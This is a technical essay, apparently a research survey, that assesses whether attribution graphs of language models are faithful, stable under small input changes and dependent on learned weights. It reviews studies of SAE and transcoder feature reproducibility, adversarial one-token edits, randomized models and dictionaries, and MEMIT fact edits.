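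They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, where Llama 3.1 8B has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". To evaluate a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb. Circuits of about 200 neurons, comparable in size to those built from SAE features, preserved the preference almost completely.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept the 257 neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the combined value of the top five logits, then picked 23 of them by hand because their descriptions seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups in an earlier CLT graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the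 capitals of other states. The agreement between two models and two kinds of unit is good evidence for the broad outline of the explanation, but not for its individual nodes.

Using neurons removes the dependence on a dictionary, but still requires a cutoff. Arora and colleagues first excluded 12 neurons manually, then dropped more than 90% of the rest in a selection by hand. When they pruned edges instead of neurons on the agreement task, a circuit needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, far too many to read. They acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably comprehensive circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily.

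Neurons are also harder to read when a concept has no neuron of its own. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron did so in almost none. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings each are active in one layer, whereas the transcoder has features specifically for red. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons substantially worse than either kind of transcoder on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison should have selected neurons by attribution instead of by how active they were.

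### A stable core, and what it leaves out

Defenders of learned dictionaries can reply that the most important features are the ones that reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. These features were more reproducible than those in Paulo and Belrose's study, partly because the dictionaries are smaller and partly because the test compares only decoder vectors.

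Gerasimov and colleagues then removed stable features from the SAE's reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to make up for their being active less often. Removing the stable features did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but together they covered much the same directions in every run, like the two dictionaries in the example with three features, so they weren't random. An unstable node may therefore stand for something real in the model that another run would divide up differently.

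Shabalin and Piotrowski found that much of the stable core in transcoders consists of near-copies of single MLP neurons. In most of their runs, these neuron features made up more than half of the features that reappeared. They also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's own derivatives, though that agreement was low. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was about 0.3 with all features, about the same with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with only the others. By this measure, the reproducible features are also the more faithful ones. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested. In early layers the share was a third or less, so the steps closest to the prompt are probably the most exposed to the choice of seed.

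Restricting a graph to this core would make it more reproducible but leave a lot out. In the transcoder experiments, features found in both runs produced only 14% to 30% of all activations, and the percentage was lowest in the largest dictionaries. Yet Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally give more complete graphs, so researchers have a good reason to use the sizes at which features reproduce worst. JumpReLU may ease this conflict. In the GPT-2 experiments, JumpReLU SAEs had fewer unstable features than TopK SAEs at similar reconstruction quality, and Shabalin and Piotrowski mention that a substantial number of features other than neuron features recur in JumpReLU transcoders.

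Gerasimov and colleagues also tried building the core into the dictionary. They pooled features from several SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. Its reconstructions were nearly as good as an ordinary SAE's, but some features became less reproducible during training, which suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

An average over many texts can also hide a loss that matters for a single prompt. In GPT-2, 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. A model has to track parts of words to complete an acronym or find a rhyme, so a graph limited to stable features might lose more on those prompts than it does on average.

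## Whether a small input change can alter the graph but not the output

The choice of dictionary and cutoff can change an attribution graph even when the prompt stays the same. Saliency maps were fragile in a different way, because small changes to the input altered them. Researchers have tested such changes on the kind of features that serve as a graph's nodes, but there appears to be no published test on whole graphs.

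### A matching test

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the saliency result in a form that carries over. For a typical input, an attacker can find a change of size at most $\epsilon$ that moves the output by no more than a multiple of $\epsilon$ and still moves the map a long way. For a language model, let $p$ and $p'$ be the next-token probabilities on the original prompt $x$ and a changed prompt $x'$, and let $G$ and $G'$ be the two graphs. The graph is fragile at $x$ if some $x'$ satisfies

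$$d(x, x') \le \epsilon, \qquad D(p, p') \le \tau, \qquad S(G, G') \le b$$

where $d$ is the size of the change to the prompt, $D$ the change in the output and $S$ the similarity of the graphs. The tolerances $\epsilon$ and $\tau$ are small, and $b$ is a baseline.

The condition on the output should cover the whole distribution. If the top token's probability falls from 90% to 50%, it may still be the top token, but the model's behavior has clearly changed. One suitable $D$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which would be at least 0.4 here.

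The simplest choice for $S$ is the Jaccard index, the number of nodes in both graphs divided by the number in at least one. Two graphs with 55 nodes each that share 44 of them score 44/66, or 0.67, although only a fifth of each graph's nodes are missing from the other. The index counts a node with 10% of the influence the same as one with 0.1%, so the test also needs a rank correlation between the influence scores. This correlation should include nodes that appear in only one graph, with their influence set to zero in the other. If it covered only shared nodes, two graphs that share three nodes out of a hundred could have a perfect correlation.

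Both numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Tracing the same prompt twice should give an overlap of 1, but unrelated prompts don't necessarily give 0, because some features are active on almost any text. A useful test would compare the changed prompt's graph with graphs for unrelated prompts and for random changes of the same size.

The test requires a new graph for $x'$, since each local replacement model fits only its own prompt. Everything else should stay fixed, including the pruning settings, which vary between studies. For example, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) starts from the 4,096 most influential feature nodes and keeps 95% of the edge influence, whereas Hanna and Ameisen start from 7,500 nodes.

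### Small changes in text

An attack on an image can raise a pixel's value from 120 to 121, which nobody can see. But the smallest edit to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Any reader can see that edit, and it can reverse the meaning, as adding "not" often does.

Li and colleagues, who tested SAE features with one-token edits, connect edits to meaning with an assumption:

$$L_1\, d_x \;\le\; d_c \;\le\; L_2\, d_x$$

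Here $d_x$ is the number of token edits between two prompts, $d_c$ is the distance between their meanings, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. For a single edit, $d_x$ is 1, so the assumption only requires the change in meaning to be between $L_1$ and $L_2$. The upper limit $L_2$ has to be large enough to cover a change from "good" to "bad" in a film review, and the same limit applies to a change from "good" to "fine". The assumption also rules out perfect synonyms, because $L_1$ is positive. Allowing only one edit therefore limits how much of the text changes but doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays nearly the same.

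Adding random noise to the token embeddings would be closer to changing pixels, because the noise can be arbitrarily small. The noisy embeddings would no longer match any token, so nobody could type the changed prompt. The test would still show whether a graph is stable under very small changes to the input, which is what the saliency experiments measured for saliency maps.

Méloux and colleagues added noise to embeddings in GPT-2 small to create a corrupted version of each prompt, which their method compares with the original. They left the original prompt, the one being explained, unchanged. They varied the strength of the noise from 0.01 to 5 and found that the overlap between circuits was most variable at around 0.2. The experiment shows that a circuit depends on the comparison a researcher chooses, but it did not test whether adding noise to a prompt would change that prompt's attribution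 graph.

Small changes are well defined for images, but the existing work there also addresses different questions. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verification software to prove that a circuit from a vision model stays close to the full model for every image in a small region. They report that even infinitesimal changes could make circuits that other methods had found from sample images stop matching the model. Their work tests whether a fixed circuit still matches the model, whereas fragility is about whether a newly traced graph would look different. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays the same under limited edits to the dataset used to find it, rather than edits to a single prompt.

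*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) comes closer to testing this for features. It examines SAE features in an image encoder, using pictures altered by random noise or by small deliberate changes. But the deliberate changes make the model give the wrong label, so one would expect the features to change too. Researchers could test whether the graph changes while the output stays the same in models that handle both images and text, because they can already trace attribution graphs for these models and could alter the image too slightly for anyone to notice.

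### One-token changes to SAE features

Li and colleagues used public SAEs for three open models. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B use JumpReLU, and the one for Llama-3-8B uses TopK. The prompts came from four datasets: harmful and harmless requests, business and sports headlines, positive and negative film reviews, and generated sentences about the arts and the sciences. For each combination of dataset, model and SAE, they selected 200 pairs of unrelated prompts.

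They added the words "The previous sentence is about" to each prompt and read the features at the final token, where the model should have gathered the content of the sentence. To compare two prompts, they calculated

$$\frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the two lists of feature activations and $I_k$ picks out the $k$ most active features. They set $k$ to the number of features active on the unrelated prompt of the pair. Because both sets have $k$ members, this overlap is higher than the Jaccard index for the same data. An overlap of 0.70, for example, is a Jaccard index of 0.54.

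The researchers kept only pairs whose initial overlap was below 0.30, or 0.35 for Gemma-2-2B. This gives a rough baseline for unrelated prompts, but it is biased low because they discarded pairs with more overlap.

An automated search then looked for the single token that would change the features most, either by replacing a token in the prompt or by being added at the end. On the harmful requests, with the 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma-2-9B, one token typically reduced the feature overlap with the original prompt to between 20% and 30%, no more than the overlap for an unrelated prompt. The headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" kept 23.8% of its top features when the search replaced "Depot" with "UITableView", a programming term.

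The search could also move the features toward those of a chosen, unrelated prompt, and it nearly doubled their overlap. In one example, changing "sales" to "defenses" in "Federated sales decline in August" raised the overlap with a headline about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj from 27.1% to 61.3%.

Other runs searched for input changes that would switch a single feature on or off. They succeeded for more than 60% of the selected features, and for about 90% when switching features off. They consistently failed to switch on a prompt's least active features, many of which are probably never active on any text. In "Colgate to cut workforce", replacing "to" with "mycelium" moved the fourth most active feature down to rank 1,247. Results for the other models and datasets were similar.

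Ordinary edits had much less effect. Li and colleagues had a language model write 50 versions of each prompt with one word replaced by a synonym, and averaged the overlap with the original.

| Model | Features in the SAE | Overlap after a synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

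Swapping in a synonym still replaces more than a quarter of the top features, and in both Gemma models the larger dictionary did slightly worse. But none of the features the researchers tracked switched on or off. They tracked the most active features of each prompt, so the ones that dropped out were probably weaker. Ghorbani and colleagues found a similar gap with saliency maps, which random noise changed far less than a deliberate attack did.

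### Did the model itself change?

The SAE features might have changed because the model's own activations did. Li and colleagues checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. Each probe detected one concept, such as whether a headline was about business, with at least 90% accuracy on the original activations. On 600 prompts that the search had changed, the rate at which the probes missed the concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and it did not rise in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks do not substantially alter the model's internal representations.

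I doubt the probes can support that much.

A model's answer to a yes-or-no question can stay the same while most of the activations behind it change. The comparison judges the model by this easy test and the SAE by a strict one, but SAE features also do well on the easy test. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) trained probes on SAE features to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied six kinds of ordinary edit. The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones at least 90% of the time, although 4.2% to 9.5% of their individual decisions changed. These edits were not adversarial, so the two experiments are not fully comparable, but they suggest that some of the contrast between the model and the SAE comes from the choice of measure.

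Li and colleagues also read the model's short summaries of the original and changed prompts. The summaries sometimes differed but rarely mentioned the inserted token. The researchers didn't measure the next-token probabilities, so the condition $D(p, p') \le \tau$ remains unchecked.

### From features to graphs

The results cover which features are active, and therefore which nodes could appear in a graph, but not edges or influence scores. They also come from SAEs rather than transcoders. The nearest equivalent for transcoders is Ladner and Althoff's synonym test, which gave average Jaccard indices of 0.57 to 0.79. The SAE results in the table convert to Jaccard indices of roughly 0.49 to 0.58. The transcoders look somewhat more stable, but the two tests used feature lists of different lengths, and neither excluded prompts whose output changed.

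A whole graph could change less than the features at the final token. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a changed token cannot affect the features at earlier positions. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens with 100 active features each, and an edit to the eleventh token replaces 75 of the 100 features at that position and every later one. The Jaccard index at each of those positions is 25/175, or 0.14. For all 20 positions together, it is 1,250/2,750, or 0.45.

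Pruning could make the displayed graphs more alike or more different. The lost features may have had too little influence to appear in the displayed graph at all, or they may have included a feature that fell just below its threshold, which removed a whole path. The surviving nodes can also have different edges, because the edit changes the attention weights and normalization denominators. A list of active features isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

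### When a changed feature set is correct

One could object that the features should change because the word did. A headline containing "UITableView" is no longer quite about a shop, so software features should replace retail features. This objection doesn't apply to saliency maps, where the two pictures looked identical.

It works less well when the word that a feature responds to is still there. Li and colleagues studied a feature in Gemma-2-9B that responds to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". It was active on "hurled" in a sentence about a man who "was stabbed several times" and later hurled a radio. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the feature off at that verb, although the man still hurled the radio. But the phrase "Mesozoic times" could have put the model in an unusual state, so the case isn't conclusive.

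Changing punctuation allows a cleaner comparison because it can leave every word in place. Mei and Ma edited 1,000 prompts, such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." They measured the active features of 27 SAEs from eight models, always at the last token of a phrase the edit did not change.

| Edit | Example | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped word | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.78 |
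| Added punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.69 |
| Added format label | "Prompt:" at the start | 0.38 |
| Added unrelated sentence | A sentence about an office window | 0.38 |

On average, adding punctuation changed more features than replacing a word did. So the feature changes don't simply follow the meaning of the text, and a changed word can't explain all of them.

The feature changes could still reflect real changes inside the model. When Mei and Ma blocked attention to the added sentence in Pythia-70M, the typical feature response fell to 5.5% of its original size, so most of the response depended on the model attending to that sentence. Features they had selected for consistent responses also moved in the predicted direction 95% of the time on new edits of the same kind, compared with 76% for random features from the same pool. Unstable thresholds alone would be unlikely to produce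 such consistent changes.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found a similar mixture when they added adjectives to nouns. Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's features switched off, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. An attribution graph covers all the layers, so it might still show such a feature at the earlier layer. About 80% of these earlier-active features had pre-activations near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. For JumpReLU SAEs, "near zero" includes everything up to the feature's own threshold, so some of these features may have fallen just below it.

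How much this matters depends on what the features are used for. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), which studies TopK SAEs, argues that a feature should remain available whenever the meaning of the input stays the same. An attribution graph has to meet a different standard because it is meant to explain an output. If a comma changes many features but not the next-token probabilities, the changed features should mostly have little influence on the output, and pruning should remove most of them. Researchers could check this by testing whether the most influential nodes stay largely the same, even though the lists of active features may differ a great deal.

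### The deciding experiment

Researchers could start by making small changes to a prompt, such as adding noise to its embeddings, adding commas or swapping in synonyms, and keep only the changes that leave the next-token probabilities almost the same. They would then trace the graphs for the original and changed prompts and look for pairs whose influential nodes differ about as much as those of unrelated prompts. Random changes would show how common such pairs are, and a deliberate search would show how much the graphs can differ. If even that search found no such pairs, the saliency failure would not have carried over in this form.

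If such pairs exist, an intervention could show whether the model's computation has changed or only the graph. Suppose a group of "Texas" features dominates the first graph and is missing from the second. These features are already at zero on the second prompt, so switching them off there would do nothing. Researchers would instead remove the features' decoder directions from the true MLP outputs, which include the parts represented by error nodes. If this damages the answer about equally on both prompts, the model still relies on the same directions, and the second graph includes them only in its error nodes. That would be a worse form of the saliency failure, since a gradient is at least correct at both points. If removing the directions damages the answer only on the first prompt, the model solved the two prompts in different ways, and the difference between the graphs is accurate.

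## Whether the graph depends on what the model has learned

Stability alone is a poor standard for an explanation. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a network's last layers with random numbers, Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed. They should have changed, because the network no longer made the same decisions. This test only required randomizing the model and computing the map again. An attribution graph also depends on a dictionary with its own trained weights, so "randomization" can mean four different experiments.

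| What researchers change | What they keep | Tried on |
|---|---|---|
| All the model's weights | The dictionary from the original model | No attribution graphs so far |
| All the model's weights, then the dictionary, which they train again | The training recipe | SAEs |
| Part of the dictionary | The model | SAEs |
| A few of the model's weights | The rest of the model and the dictionary | Attribution graphs |

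### An exact match with any dictionary

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly, but this is not evidence that the graph reflects what the model has learned. The error nodes supply whatever the features miss, so the match would be just as exact with a dictionary of random numbers or an empty one. With an empty dictionary, each MLP output would be a single error node, and the graph would connect tokens and errors to the output with no readable steps in between.

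The contributions to each node also add up exactly whatever the vectors are, so this exactness doesn't depend on what the model has learned. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post, checks this on a toy cross-layer transcoder with eight layers and 96 features in each. The post mentions no training and no model for the toy to imitate. The edges still added up to every pre-activation to within rounding error, at most about $10^{-15}$.

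Dictionaries differ in how much of the influence passes through the error nodes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the error nodes from circuits built with SAEs severely disrupts the model, so the readable part of such a circuit depends on nodes that nobody can interpret. A test of whether a graph depends on learning therefore has to cover both the features and their share of the influence.

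### A random model with the old dictionary

Suppose someone replaces all the model's weights with random numbers, keeps the transcoders trained on the original model, and traces the same prompt again. The encoders now receive activations unlike any in their training data. The features that fire have no particular relation to the random MLPs' outputs, so the error nodes have to supply the difference. In a made-up example with two-dimensional vectors, a later feature has the encoder vector (1, 0), so only the first number in each vector affects it.

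| Model | True MLP output | Written by features | Error node | Error's share of the later feature's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (4, 2) | (3.6, 1.9) | (0.4, 0.1) | 10% |
| Random | (−1, 3) | (2, 1) | (−3, 2) | 60% |

The two parts add up to the true output in both rows. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. If the features produce a vector as long as the true output but unrelated to it, the squared length of the error is about twice that of the output. With no features, the error would equal the output, so the old dictionary would be worse than an empty one.

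If the model's weights were randomized and the dictionary kept, the graph would change drastically, and the method would pass the model-randomization test. But passing is almost automatic, because any dictionary fitted to the original model would no longer fit the randomized one, whether or not its features describe anything the original has learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls randomization checks necessary but not sufficient for an explanation, and this version of the check is very easy to pass.

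Error nodes also come to dominate the graph after much smaller changes. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B without changing its cross-layer transcoder (CLT). On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. As they increased the number of edited facts in the same model from one to 1,000, the replacement score fell further, from 0.47 to about 0.35, with most of the drop in the first ten edits. Completeness fell from 0.85 to 0.82, and the number of active features per token rose almost sevenfold.

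Completeness is evidently a poor indicator that a dictionary has stopped fitting. This may be partly because it measures one step at a time, while the replacement score covers whole paths. If 90% of every node's input comes from features and tokens, a three-step path keeps 73% of its influence free of errors. At 84%, it keeps only 59%. A researcher who reported only completeness could miss most of this loss.

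The order of randomization also matters. The cascading test for saliency maps randomizes the layers one after another, starting at the output. Features in the lower layers of a transformer depend only on the weights below them, so randomizing the top half would leave the activation and label of every feature in the bottom half unchanged. Only a change in their influence scores could remove these features from the displayed graph. Two groups of researchers could therefore report opposite results for the same method if one started at the output and the other at the input.

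Any such experiment also needs a reference point for "completely different". *Playing the network backward* sets one for its own attribution method by comparing the explanations from two copies of a network with independent random weights. It does this 500 times, with a new image each time, and treats the average distance as the ceiling. If the explanations from a trained and a random network differ by that amount, they have nothing in common. Experiments on attribution graphs need such a ceiling too, because even two unrelated models could share nodes.

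### A random model with a new dictionary

A fairer comparison gives the random model its own dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three kinds of random model. For the first, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained values. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings and unembeddings. The third was Pythia before any training.

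They also ran the trained model on noise, as a control in which SAEs ought to fail. Each time a token occurred, they gave it a fresh random embedding, so that no token had a consistent vector.

To score 100 random features from each SAE, the researchers had a language model read texts that activate each feature and write a description of it. The language model then saw texts with certain tokens marked, and had to judge from the description whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

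In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

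How can a network that has learned nothing have readable features? Text is already sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most sentences. Suppose the input to a layer is a combination of a few directions out of many, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is a list of strengths, nearly all zero. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$ gives

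$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W \cdot \text{noise}$$

Changing the directions does not change $z$, so the same few features are active and an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that a random MLP may even make its input look sparser. They leave open which effect dominates in a real transformer.

The features were not the same in trained and random models, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature spreads its activation over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the fraction of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its most strongly activating texts, the entropy is

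$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features represent more abstract things. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, and the features mostly detected one token or a few.

This failure differs from Guided Backprop's. Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations themselves and found that some hardly changed when the weights did. Heap and colleagues compared the grades given to explanations. The grades were similar for the trained and random models, but the features were different, and a simple measure could distinguish them. So a readable label is weak evidence that the model learned what the label describes, but the result does not show that features are insensitive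 to learning.

Some nodes in an attribution graph are therefore stronger evidence of learning than others. A node that responds to the word "Dallas" could exist in a random network, but a node that responds to many different mentions of Texas and lies on a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" is much harder to explain without learning.

Transcoders are less certain to behave as the SAEs did, because a transcoder has to imitate what an MLP computes. But a transcoder could probably still do well on a random model. If the residual stream at a position depends mainly on the token there, one feature per common token would be enough. Each feature's encoder vector would detect its token, and its decoder vector would be the random MLP's output for that token.

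### Random parts in the dictionary

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE and left the model unchanged. They first made artificial data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, combining about 20 of them in each data point, so they knew which directions an SAE should find. They then trained four types of SAE on this data, each with 3,200 features, and counted how many of the true directions the SAEs recovered.

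When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. The other three types of SAE accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, found only 3 of 3,200.

In a more realistic version, some directions appeared about once in 16 data points and others about once in 300,000. All four types now accounted for 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. One of those three was JumpReLU, the activation function Ameisen and colleagues used in their CLTs.

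This result is serious for attribution graphs because a good reconstruction makes the error nodes small. A graph could have small error nodes, readable-looking features and exact sums even if few of those features were the ones that generated the data. However, the artificial directions were independent of one another, unlike features in language models.

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which they fixed either all the decoder vectors or all the encoder vectors at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder vector could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

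They applied three standard tests of feature quality. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model predicts, from a description of a feature, which texts activate it. Probing measures how well the single best feature for a concept, such as a programming language or a profession, classifies texts. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there. The best handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing.

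Those comparisons do not all involve the same handicap. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No handicapped SAE matches the trained one on every measure. With a truly random decoder, probing performance holds up but causal editing performance falls sharply. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each measure across all their models and SAE types. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing. Saying that the handicapped SAEs "match" trained ones therefore overstates the result, though many of the gaps are small.

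The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. A vector of length 1 that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a random start $r$ can have the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$, and training is free to choose it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a vector has practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given true feature. But it can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have one of about 0.02. The encoder is free to learn as well. A tighter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31. Causal editing then fell only to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, so the tests do seem forgiving, but these SAEs had learned a good deal.

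Korznikov and colleagues tested no transcoders and do not claim that the size of the gaps would carry over, but their table suggests how the same handicaps might affect a graph. The trained SAE leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, compared with 43% for the one with the random decoder and 53% for the one with the random encoder. In a graph, the unexplained part becomes error nodes. If transcoders behave similarly, a fully random encoder or decoder would visibly lower the replacement score, and this score might separate trained from random dictionaries better than the usual SAE tests do. The soft-frozen version leaves 21% unexplained, so it would be much harder to detect.

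The earlier comparisons retrained a dictionary with a different seed, which changes the features it learns. Freezing the dictionary's parts shows how much of a good score requires learned features.

### One edited fact

Randomizing a whole model destroys all its abilities, so nobody knows what its new graph should look like. Friedman and Song avoided this problem by making one known change with MEMIT, a method that alters a few MLP layers so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question. In their main example, they edited Gemma-2-2B to say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then traced the same prompt before and after the edit, using the same CLT.

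The features that vanished related to Paris and France, including one that fires on "Louvre Museum in Paris" and another about the French Revolution. The new ones included features for Italy, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes in Rome and Avignon. Some of the new nodes were clustered at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" in layers 7 to 10, within the layers that the edit had altered. Friedman and Song took these descriptions from the texts that most activate each feature and the tokens it promotes, and did not write their own labels.

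The graph does respond sensibly to learned weights, but it also responds to much else. Over 500 edits, an average of 94.4% of the nodes in the edited model's graph were absent from the original graph, while only 27.2% of the original nodes were missing from the new one. If both averages held for a single edit, the new graph would have about 13 times as many nodes as the old one. A change to one fact can hardly account for that increase. Most of the new nodes are probably features that fire because the altered layers produce activations unlike those the CLT was trained on. The new nodes were less common among the most influential nodes than in the graph as a whole.

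To filter them out, Friedman and Song used neighborhood prompts, which ask about other subjects with the same relation and the same original answer, such as a different landmark in Paris. The edit should not affect these prompts. They measured how much features changed on them and kept only nodes whose change was larger than 99% of those changes. This left 14.0% of the edited graph and 3.2% of the original one. New nodes that passed the filter were two to three times as common among the most influential nodes as in the whole graph.

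Completeness and the replacement score changed little on the neighborhood prompts, but paraphrases of the edited fact showed the same damage as the original wording. Binder and colleagues had objected that an explanation could score well on the saliency tests just by changing, even when the model's behavior stayed nearly the same. Here the graphs were damaged where the behavior had changed and hardly at all elsewhere.

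To test whether the flagged features are involved in the answer, Friedman and Song forced groups of them to new values in the unedited model. For 24 edits, they turned up the top 5% of the new nodes. The new answer's logit typically rose by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of nodes chosen only by their influence in the edited graph. When they instead suppressed the vanished nodes, the old answer's logit fell by 42.4, compared with 41.3 for nodes chosen by influence, so comparing the two graphs added almost nothing. With the filter, influence alone did better for suppression. These figures are optimistic because they tried several strengths, up to eight times a feature's activation, and reported the best for each group.

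The method also has a confound. Friedman and Song measured each node's influence on "Paris" in the first graph and on "Rome" in the second, then ranked nodes using the difference. A node can therefore rank high because the target output changed, even if the change in weights contributed little. The lists of new and vanished nodes don't have this problem, because whether a feature is active does not depend on the chosen output. Tracing "Rome" in the unedited model as well would separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of changing the output.

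Other features had nothing to do with the facts. One appeared near the top of the list in 12 of 25 edits on unrelated subjects. It was at the subject's position, in one of the edited layers, and nobody could interpret the texts that activate it. Friedman and Song suspect that it responds to the editing itself. An edit may not resemble the way a model stores facts it learned in training, so a graph that detects edits may not detect learned facts equally well.

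### What a random network is good for

A method can give a plausible answer for a network that has learned nothing, so the natural remedy is to run it on such a network every time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to make this a statistical test. Its opening example is a version of BERT with random weights. For 300 film reviews, some summary measures of this network's activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than guessing.

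The correlations are an easy case, because they should vanish once one corrects for having looked at so many. It is harder when a result is far better than chance but no better than a random network's. For this, a researcher computes some score $T$ for the trained model and the same score $T_b$ for each of $B$ random ones. The usual p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random models with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

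With 20 random models, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the customary limit of 0.05.

Testing attribution graphs against randomized models takes more compute than *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests. The paper stresses that many alternatives to a fully random model need a single run or less, such as randomizing one block of layers or randomly rotating the activations at one layer. But if researchers rotate the activations and keep the dictionary, the features no longer fit, error nodes dominate the graph, and the trained model wins automatically. A fair comparison requires training a new dictionary for every random model, and a p-value below 0.05 requires 20 random models.

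The paper itself calls the test a low bar. A method can do better on trained networks than on random ones and still give only one of many explanations that fit equally well, just as the two dictionaries reconstructed the same activations from different features. The paper also reports that exhaustive searches on toy networks, including random ones, found many incompatible circuits for one behavior.

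Some dispute that a finding in a random network counts against a method, and Heap and colleagues raise the best objection themselves. A random network still transforms the tokens it takes in, so an SAE that finds token features in it may be describing this simple computation correctly. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs capture nothing more than this in trained models.

This objection seems right. A graph of a random network ought to be faithful to that network, so switching off a feature should change the downstream features as the graph predicts. The correlation of 0.72 between influence scores and measured effects might therefore be just as high in a random model. Experiments of that kind show that a graph describes the model it came from, but they can't show that the model learned the steps in the graph. To show that, one would need to find intermediate steps in the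 trained model's graph that are missing from the random model's graph.

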